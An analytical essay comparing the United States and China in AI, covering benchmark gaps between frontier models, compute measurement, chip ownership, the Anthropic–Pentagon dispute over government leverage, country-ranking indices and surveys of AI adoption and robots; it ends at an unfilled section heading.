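Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). The previous edition calculated its percentages from Arena's ratings. If the 2026 edition did too, the gap is about 40 points on a rating of about 1,500, and users would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. That lead is narrow, but converting it into months would require knowing how fast the ratings rise.

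The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index based on ten tests, mostly of practical work. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 when it came out in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, both at 53 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By 4 December it was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026).

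The index isn't suited to comparisons over long periods, because Artificial Analysis keeps changing the tests. Kimi K3 scored 57 in July, two points more than its stronger successor scored in October. So Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the company's separate Progress Index, which has a common scale over time. He counted the days from when the public could first use a closed model at least as good as the open one to when the open model's weights became public. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind.

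| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 and the American model it matched | About 6 months |
| ECI, July | Kimi K3 and the American frontier | 4 to 5 months |
| AI Index, April | Top American and Chinese models | 2.7% |
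| Artificial Analysis, October | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the top American model | 3 points |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the first closed model at its level | 64 days at release |

Raschka's figure compares open models with closed ones, so it leaves out Chinese models whose weights are private. It also shows that the gap depends on which models are compared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind the best closed models when it came out. Among open-weight models, China was about three months ahead.

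### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring the gap to different dates, all of them valid. American developers reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's level on 1 September, with Fable 5.1. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 52 days later, and published the weights on 4 November, 64 days after Fable 5.1. When Raschka wrote on 3 December, 93 days had passed.

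The gap also changes suddenly when new models are released. In October, Artificial Analysis had the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro three points behind the leader. Six weeks later, after Anthropic and OpenAI had released new models, it was 11 or 12 points behind. An article published just after a Chinese release will usually report a smaller gap than one published just after an American release, so an average over a year or more is a better guide than the gap on any single day.

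The choice of tasks matters at least as much. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, against 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. But K3.1 Pro's predecessor, Kimi K3, did much worse than the best American models in security tests by British and American government researchers. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it completed 17 of 32 steps on average in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the best American models completed 28.5. When asked to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target. The best American models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

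Yet China seems to be only months behind in some cyber tasks. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was as good at cyber as a model Anthropic had released four months earlier. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute put recent open models four to seven months behind the best closed models on a set of 70 narrower tests, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The open models seem to lag further behind in long attacks, where a failure at one step can stop everything after it.

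Developers can also train a model towards the tests, deliberately or by letting published questions into the training data. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind, compared with eight in CAISI's evaluation. *How far behind are open models?* similarly found that, across 17 benchmarks, open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Epoch suspects that open-weight developers optimise harder for benchmarks, which would make its own estimate of the gap too small.

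CAISI belongs to one of the competing governments, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results, so it could not drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well. Its results still don't prove that DeepSeek trained its models to do well on public tests. V4 Pro scored 74% on a well-known public test of software engineering and 44% on the private PortBench, but OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini had almost the same scores, 73% and 41%. PortBench may be harder and so produce wider gaps between models' scores. Kimi K3 came second to Fable 5 on at least one entirely private test, a set of realistic office tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026).

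Kimi K3 took nearly an hour per job on average to get that result, and it cost more to run than Opus 4.8. A model can often raise its score by working for longer, so a fair comparison has to include the cost of each answer. On the ten-test index, Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task in July, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Opus 4.8 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The newer Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2.11 per task on the October version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page, partly because it writes far more than most models.

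The price per token, which companies advertise, can be misleading. CAISI compared the cost of using DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini on tasks that both solved. The Chinese model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. A business that needs a model good enough for routine work might care more about these figures than about an eight-month gap between the best models.

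### Models that nobody outside can test

These estimates cover only models that outsiders have been able to use. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones. Raschka also notes that developers may have reached a given score earlier with private models.

Suppose an American company finishes its best model five months before releasing it, while a Chinese company takes only one month. If the American company's public model is six months ahead, its internal model is ten months ahead. If the Chinese company instead holds its model back longer than the American company does, the real gap is smaller than the public one. Nobody outside the companies knows which case is closer to the truth, though the Axios report makes a hidden American lead quite plausible.

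How much the hidden gap matters depends on what one thinks the contest is about. People who expect an intelligence explosion should worry about it most, because a company can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research. For people who care about productivity, a model that no hospital or factory has access to is of little use. If safety concerns keep the best American models inside the companies, the gap between released models could disappear while the hidden gap grows.

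### Counting computing power

Analysts measure compute by counting chips, adding up the chips' processing power, or looking at the electricity that data centres use. Counting chips is the crudest method because chips differ in speed. Nvidia's B200 does roughly two and a half times as many calculations per second as its older H100, while Huawei's 910C does about 0.8 times as many as the H100. A country with 100,000 B200s thus has about three times the processing power of one with 100,000 910Cs. For this reason, researchers often convert chip counts into the equivalent number of H100s.

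Electricity is easier to observe from outside, since satellites can photograph power stations and cooling equipment, but it can also be a misleading measure of computing power. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's largest system used 2.3 times as much electricity per calculation as Nvidia's equivalent. With the same power supply, a data centre full of Huawei's chips would do less than half as many calculations as one full of Nvidia's.

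Each country's share of the world's computing power depends heavily on how it is measured. In May 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the processing power in the AI supercomputers it had found, and China about 15%, a ratio of five to one. However, Epoch had found only about 10–20% of the world's total, and secrecy may have led it to miss a larger share of China's. The International Energy Agency estimated that American data centres used 45% of the electricity consumed by data centres worldwide in 2024, and Chinese ones 25%, a ratio of less than two to one. Those figures include ordinary computing such as email and video, so they are a weaker measure of AI computing power. Both estimates are based on where the hardware is, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia don't count as Chinese.

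A comparison of individual sites suggests that the gap in AI computing between the United States and China is still large. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch estimated that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. The 7% figure compares only two sites. Either country could have many more mid-sized ones, so the figure doesn't measure China's share of the world's compute or the ratio between the two countries' totals.

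### Training one model and serving millions of people

By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six calculations per parameter for each token of text, and answering users takes about two, so a token in training takes about as much compute as three handled for users. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens would therefore match its training compute after handling 90 trillion for users, which would take about two days at the 43 trillion tokens a day that Google reported in 2025. Real training programmes use more compute than this, because they include failed experiments and long rounds of practice on tasks, but a popular service soon needs more compute than its model took to train.

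Training and serving also need different kinds of sites. The chips in a training run constantly exchange results, so a developer benefits from having many of them close together. Users' questions can go to any data centre with a copy of the model. If two countries have the same total number of chips, the one whose largest site is smaller is therefore at a greater disadvantage in training than in serving.

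Running even a single copy of a model can take many chips. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Wen Zhou notes that storing them takes about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each. Eighteen H100s would barely hold the parameters, and answering questions takes additional memory.

A small gap between models can go together with a large gap in how many people each country can serve. If the United States has 75 units of compute and China has 15, in line with Epoch's percentages, and each uses 10 to develop its best model, the two models might be about equally good. But the United States would have 65 units left for users and China only 5, so the American advantage would grow from 5 to 1 in total compute to 13 to 1 in compute for serving users.

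Chinese developers can reduce the difference by using less computing power for each answer. They can also publish the weights so that foreign companies can run the model on their own chips. A model from a country short of chips can then reach far more people than that country's data centres could serve.

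## When a company's lead counts as a country's lead

In October 2026, China's best model scored three points below America's on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. That gap is between one model from Anthropic and one from Moonshot. Without Moonshot, China would probably have looked further behind, even with the same universities, power stations and chip factories.

Most claims about national leadership in AI rest on the results of a few companies. Anyone making such a claim has to choose one company's result to represent the country or add several together, and which country leads depends on that choice.

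### From companies to a country

The simplest way to compare countries is by their best models. This suits people who think the first country to reach AGI will win, because for them only the leader matters. But a single release can then change a country's position.

Another method is to count the companies near the top. A country with several has a more secure lead, since a bankruptcy or lawsuit at one of them would not end it. But the count depends on what "near" means. On the October index, only Anthropic and Moonshot had models within three points of the best score, which gives each country one company. A five-point range adds OpenAI. By early December, Moonshot was 11 or 12 points behind and would have dropped out of either count.

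Total compute or investment gives a better idea of what a country's whole industry could do next. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues give investment figures in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), a Stanford University paper that ranks countries.

| Method | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the best model, October 2026 | 58 | 55 | 3 points |
| Companies within three points of the best model, October 2026 | 1 | 1 | None |
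| Share of processing power in known AI supercomputers, by location, 2025 | 75% | 15% | 5 to 1 |
| Private investment in AI start-ups, 2023 | $67.2 billion | $7.8 billion | Nearly 9 to 1 |

The investment figures are old and cover only private investment in start-ups. They leave out what Google and Alibaba spend from their own profits, as well as state funds, which matter more in China.

Spending by large companies is just as easy to misread. Brookings reported that four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, and that Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion over three years. The ratio of the totals is 12 to 1, but it is 37 to 1 per year and 9 to 1 per company per year. None of these is the ratio between the two countries' spending, because the Alibaba figure leaves out Tencent, ByteDance and Huawei, which also spend heavily.

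### Ownership and location

Adding up a country's compute requires deciding which chips belong to it. In the Qatar deal, American companies may operate up to 200,000 of the 300,000 chips. Counting by location gives Qatar all 300,000, while counting by operator may leave it with only 100,000. A third method would assign the chips to whoever rents them, perhaps a bank in London.

The choice makes less difference to the United States and China, because only 10% of the processing power is located outside the two countries. Suppose that American companies own 6 of those 10 percentage points and rent out 3 of the 6 to Chinese developers. The United States would then lead China by 81% to 15% when counted by owner, a little over 5 to 1, and by 78% to 18% when counted by user, a little over 4 to 1.

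Each method suits a different purpose. Location matters most in an emergency, because the host government can cut the power or send in inspectors. Ownership determines who receives the profits and who can refuse to serve a customer. The user matters most for judging which developer could train the next frontier model.

Chips are hard to assign to a country. Nvidia, an American company, designs its chips, but they come from Taiwanese factories and usually contain South Korean memory. America's lead in chips is therefore mostly a lead in designing them, and the country could lose much of the benefit if Taiwan's factories stopped shipping.

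### Researchers, investors and published weights

Google bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014. People who compare frontier models count DeepMind's Gemini models as American, while Fattorini and colleagues list DeepMind among Britain's strengths. Both classifications are reasonable. Britain has many of the researchers, who pay taxes there and may start companies there, but Google decides what to release and who can use it.

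A company can also change countries. Manus, which makes AI agents, started in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy it. If companies were counted by headquarters, Manus would have been Chinese, then Singaporean, then American once the sale went through, even though largely the same people were doing the work. China's commerce ministry opened a review of the sale, so Beijing evidently thought it still had some power over the company after the move.

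Foreign investors matter less than one might expect in deciding which country a company's lead belongs to, because owning shares often brings little control. OpenAI's backers include SoftBank of Japan and MGX of Abu Dhabi. Stanford counts their money as American investment because an American start-up received it. Some of the profits may go abroad, but Abu Dhabi can't decide what OpenAI's next model will do. Alibaba's shares trade in New York and many of its shareholders are foreign, but regulators in Beijing have far more power over the company than those shareholders do.

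Companies can download and run an open-weight model even if it was made in another country. American companies can run Kimi K3.1 Pro themselves, but Chinese companies can't do the same with Claude or GPT, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep their weights private and don't sell to China. If an open Chinese model took first place, American companies could match China's best within days by downloading it, leaving China with only the know-how for building the next one.

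The same thing can happen to American models. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them from an institute of the People's Liberation Army, described a military chatbot they had built on Meta's Llama. Meta's terms forbade military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce them in China.

### Whether a government can call on a company's lead

A company with the best AI model gives its home government an advantage over a rival state only if that government can use the model for its own purposes, including ones the company dislikes.

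In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the American defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, tested whether a company's lead counts as its country's lead. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and it argued that existing law did not address the surveillance that AI makes possible.

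The two sides disagreed more about permission than about technology. The court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy and could not directly see how the department used its models.

On 24 February Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree and threatened it with two nearly opposite measures. He could declare the company a supply-chain risk and shut it out, or he could invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government direct private industry, to declare Anthropic essential and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could no longer do business with it. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's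 measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

The courts have disagreed about how far a government may go in punishing a company that refuses. In August the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, though it said the department was free to choose another supplier. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge replied that the law does not treat a contractor's honest and open restrictions as a supply-chain risk.

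On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) predicts that the full court will take the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018.

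Anthropic did not give Washington the two permissions it wanted, and Washington found another supplier rather than carry out its threat to compel the company. By June the department had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic, MeriTalk reported.

The government could switch suppliers because several American companies have similar models. OpenAI matched Anthropic's November record on Epoch AI's index within about a week, so a department without Claude would not have been behind for long, at least on general ability. Even so, the district court noted in August that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, in sensitive areas. Anthropic's lead evidently gave it some bargaining power.

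A government can use a company's lead most easily when the lead is small, because it can turn to a competitor if the company refuses to cooperate. If one company were far ahead of everyone, as some people expect during an intelligence explosion, there would be no substitute, and the government would have to accept the company's terms or compel it to cooperate. Even if the government could use the Defense Production Act to force the company to hand over an existing model, it would still need the company's researchers to build the next one, and they could resign.

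### What Beijing can demand

Chinese companies have less room to refuse their government. A 2017 law requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work, and developers must register a chatbot with the internet regulator before offering it to the public. State-backed investors hold small "golden shares" in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, and these shares give them a say in management. The legal scholar Angela Zhang, cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), argues that Beijing used its crackdown on internet platforms to push big technology companies towards AI and other core technologies.

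No leading Chinese developer is known to have taken its government to court over military use of its models. Chinese companies may still bargain in private or delay, and outsiders would seldom hear about it. But the Chinese government can probably count on a larger share of its companies' abilities than the American government can, although Chinese companies have weaker models and fewer chips.

The US government finds it easier to forbid companies from doing something than to order them to do it. Nvidia is eager to sell to Chinese customers, and its shareholders gain from selling the best chips to as many countries as possible, whereas the government wants the United States to have better chips than China. America's lead in available computing power therefore depends partly on the government restricting sales by its most successful chip company. Whether it should restrict them is a separate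 dispute about market share and Huawei.

### A race between American companies

Some people argue that the race to AGI is mainly between American companies. According to Epoch AI's data, every change of lead since 2023 has been from one American company to another. If Anthropic spends an extra month on safety tests, OpenAI is more likely to overtake it than China's Moonshot is.

Claims about companies and countries often rest on the same reasoning. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "dominance doctrine" for the belief that whoever is first will dominate, whether a company or a state. It quotes an Anthropic pitch deck, which said that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Because the deck was a pitch to investors, "anyone" included rival companies such as OpenAI.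 The paper also quotes Amodei's argument that companies in democracies must have better models than China's "if we want to prevail", where the winner would be a group of countries rather than a company.

Abiri describes how companies and officials use the idea of a national AI race to oppose regulation. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. Two months later the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the final act omitted it. A rule that slows all American companies equally doesn't change their order, so a company that opposes the rule as a threat to its lead has to point to a foreign rival.

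The main reply is that governments have made the companies' race their own through export controls, contracts and subsidies. Of these, contracts seem the least important for AGI. Anthropic's agreement with the US government was worth at most $200 million over two years, about 0.03% of what four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone, which makes the government a minor customer. Its largest recent subsidies, under the CHIPS and Science Act, went mainly to chip factories, which any use of AI would need.

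Export controls are much stronger evidence for the reply, because they affect how far behind the nearest foreign rival is. They restrict DeepSeek's access to chips but not OpenAI's.

For now, competition among American companies seems to be the main influence on how fast they develop AI, while competition between the United States and China affects who can buy chips and how much regulation the companies face. If there were no Chinese developers, American companies would still compete for customers, investors and researchers, and would probably go nearly as fast. But if the leading American company had only Chinese rivals, it would be months ahead of them and could slow down for a while without being overtaken. The effect of each kind of competition would change if a Chinese company drew level, or if either government took control of its leading developers.

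### Indices that rank whole countries

Some researchers combine many kinds of evidence to try to avoid judging a country by only a few companies. Fattorini and colleagues compare 36 countries on 42 indicators, such as research papers, patents, investment and AI laws. They group the indicators into eight "pillars", including research, the economy and infrastructure.

They first put every indicator on a scale from 0 to 100:

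score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value).

The index is a weighted average of its pillars, and each pillar is a weighted average of its indicators. Four senior members of the team proposed weights from 0 to 10, and the index uses the median. Research has a weight of 10, the economy 8, infrastructure 6 and education 2. Some weights are low because the data are poor, not because the team thought the subject unimportant. Users can set their own weights in the online version, Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool*.

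In 2023 the United States scored 70, China 40 and Britain 27. But the order of countries, even at the top, can depend on how the measures are weighted. The United States produced 61 notable models that year and China 15, while China granted nearly three times as many AI patents as the United States. The approximate scores below assume that the lowest country had almost none of either.

| | Notable models | AI patents | Average with Stanford's weights, 9 and 8 | Average with weights of 6 and 10 |
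|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100 | 34 | 69 | 59 |
| China | 25 | 100 | 60 | 72 |

With Stanford's weights, the American average is (9 × 100 + 8 × 34) / 17, or about 69. China would come first if models received less than about 47% of the combined weight. Neither weighting is plainly wrong, though a patent on a trivial improvement counts as much as one on a breakthrough.

The full index has 40 other indicators, and the United States led by 30 points, so it would still be first after this change. Lower positions are less secure. Britain was third overall and India fourth, less than two points behind, but on the innovation part of the index, India was third and Britain was below fourth.

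The scale can also be misleading over time. If the United States doubled its notable models to 122 and China again produced 15, China's score for models would fall from 25 to 12. Missing data also affects the scores. China had figures for only 83% of the indicators in 2023, and the researchers filled each gap with the median country's value. Taiwan, despite its chip factories, is not among the 36 countries.

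The ranking per person is very different, with Luxembourg first, Singapore second and the United States third. It shows how much AI activity there is for each inhabitant, but totals are a better guide to power because a rival has to deal with a country's whole industry. Even the ranking by totals includes some rates, such as the share of workers with AI skills. This is partly why Luxembourg scored 26.3 for economic competitiveness, close to China's 27.1, although China has about 2,000 times as many people.

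The Global AI Index, from the British news company Tortoise Media, is broader. Fattorini and colleagues report that it ranks 83 countries on 122 indicators of implementation, innovation and investment. Some indicators, such as total public spending on research, are not specific to AI. Not all of the index's data are public, so outsiders can't fully check how much a ranking depends on the choices behind it.

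Stanford's index also lacks an important measure, the share of businesses that use AI. Fattorini and colleagues considered including it, but the surveys covered too few countries.

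## How AI use and its economic effect are compared between countries

Several surveys and estimates of AI use cover both the United States and China, but they disagree widely, even on which country uses AI more.

Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Imagine an insurance company with 100 employees. Eighty have tried a chatbot at work, 40 use one every week, and AI drafts 10% of the company's letters. The company settles 1% more claims with the same staff. Someone could put its use of AI at 80%, 40%, 10% or 1%. A survey that asks firms whether they use AI would record a yes both for this company and for a bank whose AI agents do half the work. People who expect the country that uses AI most widely to win should care mainly about the 1% gain in output, because they expect power to come from economic growth. Most international figures are closer to the 80%, the share of employees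 who have tried AI.

### Per person and in total

In November 2025 Microsoft estimated that 26.3% of working-age Americans and 15.4% of working-age Chinese used generative AI. CSIS converted these shares into user counts of about 58 million in America and 150 million in China. China therefore had 2.6 times as many users as America, even though the share of Americans using it was 1.7 times as high.

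The total number of users reflects a country's population more than its use of AI. China has about 4.4 times as many working-age people as the United States, so it has more users whenever the share of them who use AI is above 23% of the American share. The total matters to a company that wants customers or data from them, but the share is a better guide to how much AI could be changing the way a country works.

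By the first quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI was 31.3% in the United States and 16.4% in China, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). With the same population figures, that is about 69 million American users and 160 million Chinese users. America's lead per person had grown to 1.9 to 1, and China's lead in total users had shrunk to 2.3 to 1. In the second quarter the American share reached 33.0%, which left the country in 21st place, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's September edition. If winning meant having the highest use per person, the United Arab Emirates would be ahead, with 70.1%.

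### How Microsoft arrives at its figures

Microsoft estimates AI use in each country from usage data rather than surveys. According to *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the company checks how many of the Windows users who share diagnostic data visited certain AI services. It adjusts the result for how many people in each country have a computer or tablet, then estimates phone use from the country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic.

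Suppose that 10% of a country's working-age people use AI on a computer, and that its phones generate twice as much web traffic as its computers. Microsoft would then estimate that 20% use AI on a phone. To avoid counting people twice, it subtracts those who use both, assuming that people who use AI on a computer are no more likely than anyone else to use it on a phone. The overlap is then 10% of 20%, or 2%, which leaves a total of 28%. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the real overlap is probably larger, so 28% would be slightly too high. More importantly, most of the 28% comes from assumptions about phones and not from anything Microsoft observed.

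Microsoft's threshold for counting someone as an AI user is also very low. A single visit to ChatGPT is enough, as long as the person has at least 90 minutes of recorded computer activity a month. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that those 90 minutes include all computer activity, not just time spent on AI. MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) describes the measure as how many people use AI daily, which would be a much stricter test.

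The method has particular problems in China. Microsoft tracks 19 services, including DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, but not ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao or Moonshot's Kimi, which are among the best-known Chinese chatbots. By early 2026, China's internet regulator had registered 1,177 generative AI services, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute. *Generative AI users in China reach 515 million by June 2025* (Cao, 2025) cites a survey in which more than 90% of Chinese users preferred domestic models. Microsoft would also miss someone who uses only the assistant in a Chinese car, or only the Doubao assistant that Brookings describes on a ZTE phone.

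Adding the missing services would raise China's figure, but perhaps not by much, since many people who use Doubao have probably tried DeepSeek and are therefore already counted. Misra and colleagues also warn that Microsoft has limited data on parts of China. Where unusually few users share their data, the company blends the national figure with the world average. China's figure has stayed close to that average (15.4% against 15.1% in the first half of 2025, and 16.3% for both in the second half). This could be a coincidence or the result of a large adjustment.

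Even the 2025 paper has two figures for China. The first, 15.4%, averages data going back to late 2024, before DeepSeek's R1 model became popular. The second, a three-month average for mid-2025, is 20%, or more than 195 million people. The American share was around 25% at that time, only about 1.25 times China's.

### China's own count of users

The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which compiles the country's official internet statistics, reports far more generative AI users in China than Microsoft does. It counted 515 million in June 2025, or 36.5% of the population, according to Xinhua's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln* (2025). Huanqiu gives its figure for December 2025 as 602 million, or 42.8%. 郑 (2026), in *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！最新报告发布*, reported for Chinese state media that there were more than 700 million users by the middle of 2026, over half the population.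 王 (2026), in *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人*, says this last figure is a calculated estimate.

CNNIC counts more than four times as many AI users in China as Microsoft's share implies. CNNIC's count also rose by about 100 million in the first half of 2026, while Microsoft found that China's share rose by 0.1 percentage points in the first quarter, the smallest increase of any economy on its list.

Microsoft's large American lead in use per person may owe a lot to its method, because the two countries are close when each one's figure comes from its own surveys. Even if a fifth of the 700 million users in CNNIC's count were children or over 64, the other 560 million would make up about 57% of working-age Chinese. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI by August 2025, almost a year before the Chinese figure. Their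 result is roughly twice Microsoft's American figure for that year. Comparing CNNIC's count with Microsoft's 33% for America would put China well ahead per person as well, but the two figures were produced in completely different ways.

Neither survey figure measures how much people do with AI. According to 郑, CNNIC's report found that 76.0% of Chinese users had asked generative AI questions and 32.5% had used it for work summaries, meeting notes or slides. The second group would be about 228 million people, more than the working-age population of the United States, but it includes both people who made one set of slides and people who give AI an hour's work every day.

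### Surveys of firms

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey samples about 1.2 million businesses, which makes it the best source on American firms. It used to ask whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services", and about 9% said yes in mid-2025. Late that year the bureau began asking about use in any business function, and the share rose to about 18%. Most of that increase must come from the change in wording. A bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one.

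The consulting firm McKinsey reported in 2025 that 78% of companies used AI in at least one business function. McKinsey surveyed about 1,500 people online, many of them at large companies, whereas the Census Bureau's sample includes hairdressers and small builders. Both figures could be accurate for the firms they cover. In an economy with 90 firms of five people and ten firms of 500, if only the large firms use AI, 10% of firms use it but 92% of employees work for a firm that does. If a fifth of the staff at those large firms use it, 18% of all employees use AI.

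Industry surveys that cover both countries also give mixed results. In a 2024 survey by the software company SAS and Coleman Parkes Research, 83% of Chinese organisations were using generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones. But CSIS notes that America was slightly ahead in fully implementing it, so which country led depended on whether the question was about any use or full implementation. In McKinsey's survey, 57% of respondents in North America and 56% in Greater China regularly used AI for work. These totals seem to include people who also used it privately, who made up 42% of respondents in North America and 31% in Greater China. The other 15% and 25% used it only for work. Greater China usually includes Hong Kong and Taiwan, so McKinsey's figures don't exactly compare China with America.

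SAS sells AI software, McKinsey sells advice on adopting it, and Microsoft sells Copilot, one of the 19 services it tracks. All three benefit when executives believe that their competitors are moving quickly, so the surveys may overstate AI use in general. The difference between the two countries is less suspect, because a seller would want both figures to be high.

The most comparable official Chinese figure covers only manufacturers. 郑 reports that more than 30% of manufacturers "above designated size", which in Chinese statistics means annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million), used AI by June 2026. The Census Bureau's 18% was six months older and covered employers of every size in nearly every industry. China could therefore have the higher figure even if a Chinese factory were no more likely to use AI than an American factory of the same size. A plant that uses AI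 only in one camera that checks for scratches also counts the same towards the 30% as a plant that plans all its production with AI.

The same figures give some idea of China's progress towards its "AI Plus" target of more than 70% penetration by 2027. If the target refers to people who use generative AI, China is roughly on course. The share reported by CNNIC rose by 6.3 percentage points in the second half of 2025 and by a little over seven in the first half of 2026, to 50%. At seven points per half-year, it would reach 71% by the end of 2027. If the target refers to manufacturers, China was less than halfway to 70% in June 2026.

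Purchases of smart devices are another possible measure, since the policy mentions them. CNNIC found that 38.7% of internet users had bought smart hardware online in the previous six months. But this figure leaves out people who already owned a device or bought one in a shop, and it is unclear how many of the devices used AI for anything important.

### Robots as a measure of physical use

Counts of chatbot users and office software leave out much of what AI might do in factories. According to CSIS, China had 2,027,200 factory robots in operation in 2024 and the United States had 393,700, a ratio of just over five to one. China installed nearly nine times as many new robots as the United States that year, so its lead in the total is likely to grow.

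Whether China or the United States has more robots per factory worker depends on how China's factory workers are counted. American factories employ about 13 million people and have roughly 300 robots for every 10,000 workers. If China has 100 million factory workers, it has about 200 robots per 10,000, fewer than the United States. But some Chinese employment statistics leave out many small and rural firms and give a total nearer 40 million. With that total, China has about 500 per 10,000, well above the American figure.

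These robots don't necessarily use AI. The standard definition of an industrial robot is an automatically controlled, reprogrammable arm or similar device that moves along at least three axes. An arm that welds the same spot on every car qualifies, and so does one that uses a camera and a trained model to pick mixed parts out of a bin. The share of robots that use AI would have to be about five times as high in the United States as in China for the two countries to have the same number of AI robots. For example, if 5% of Chinese robots and 26% of American ones used AI (both percentages are invented), each country would have around 100,000.

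Humanoid robots depend more on AI, and China makes far more of them than it did a year ago. 郑 reports that Chinese companies offered more than 400 humanoid models in the first half of 2026, and that the country was expected to produce more than 100,000 robots over the year. That averages about 250 robots per model, which suggests that most models are still in small trials. Production figures also include robots that go to showrooms and research laboratories.

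In the table of main figures, America leads on Microsoft's estimate, and China leads on SAS's survey and the number of robots. The figures in the other rows are nearly equal or cover groups too different to compare.

| What the figure counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Working-age people who visited an AI service (Microsoft, early 2026) | 31.3% | 16.4% |
| People who use generative AI (each country's own surveys and estimates) | About 55% of people aged 18–64, August 2025 | Over 50% of the population, mid-2026 |
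| Organisations using generative AI (SAS, 2024) | 65% | 83% |
| Respondents who use AI for work (McKinsey) | 57% in North America | 56% in Greater China |
| Firms using AI (official figures) | About 18% of employers, end of 2025 | Over 30% of larger manufacturers, mid-2026 |
| Factory robots in operation, 2024 | 393,700 | 2,027,200 |

### Whether AI shows up in American productivity

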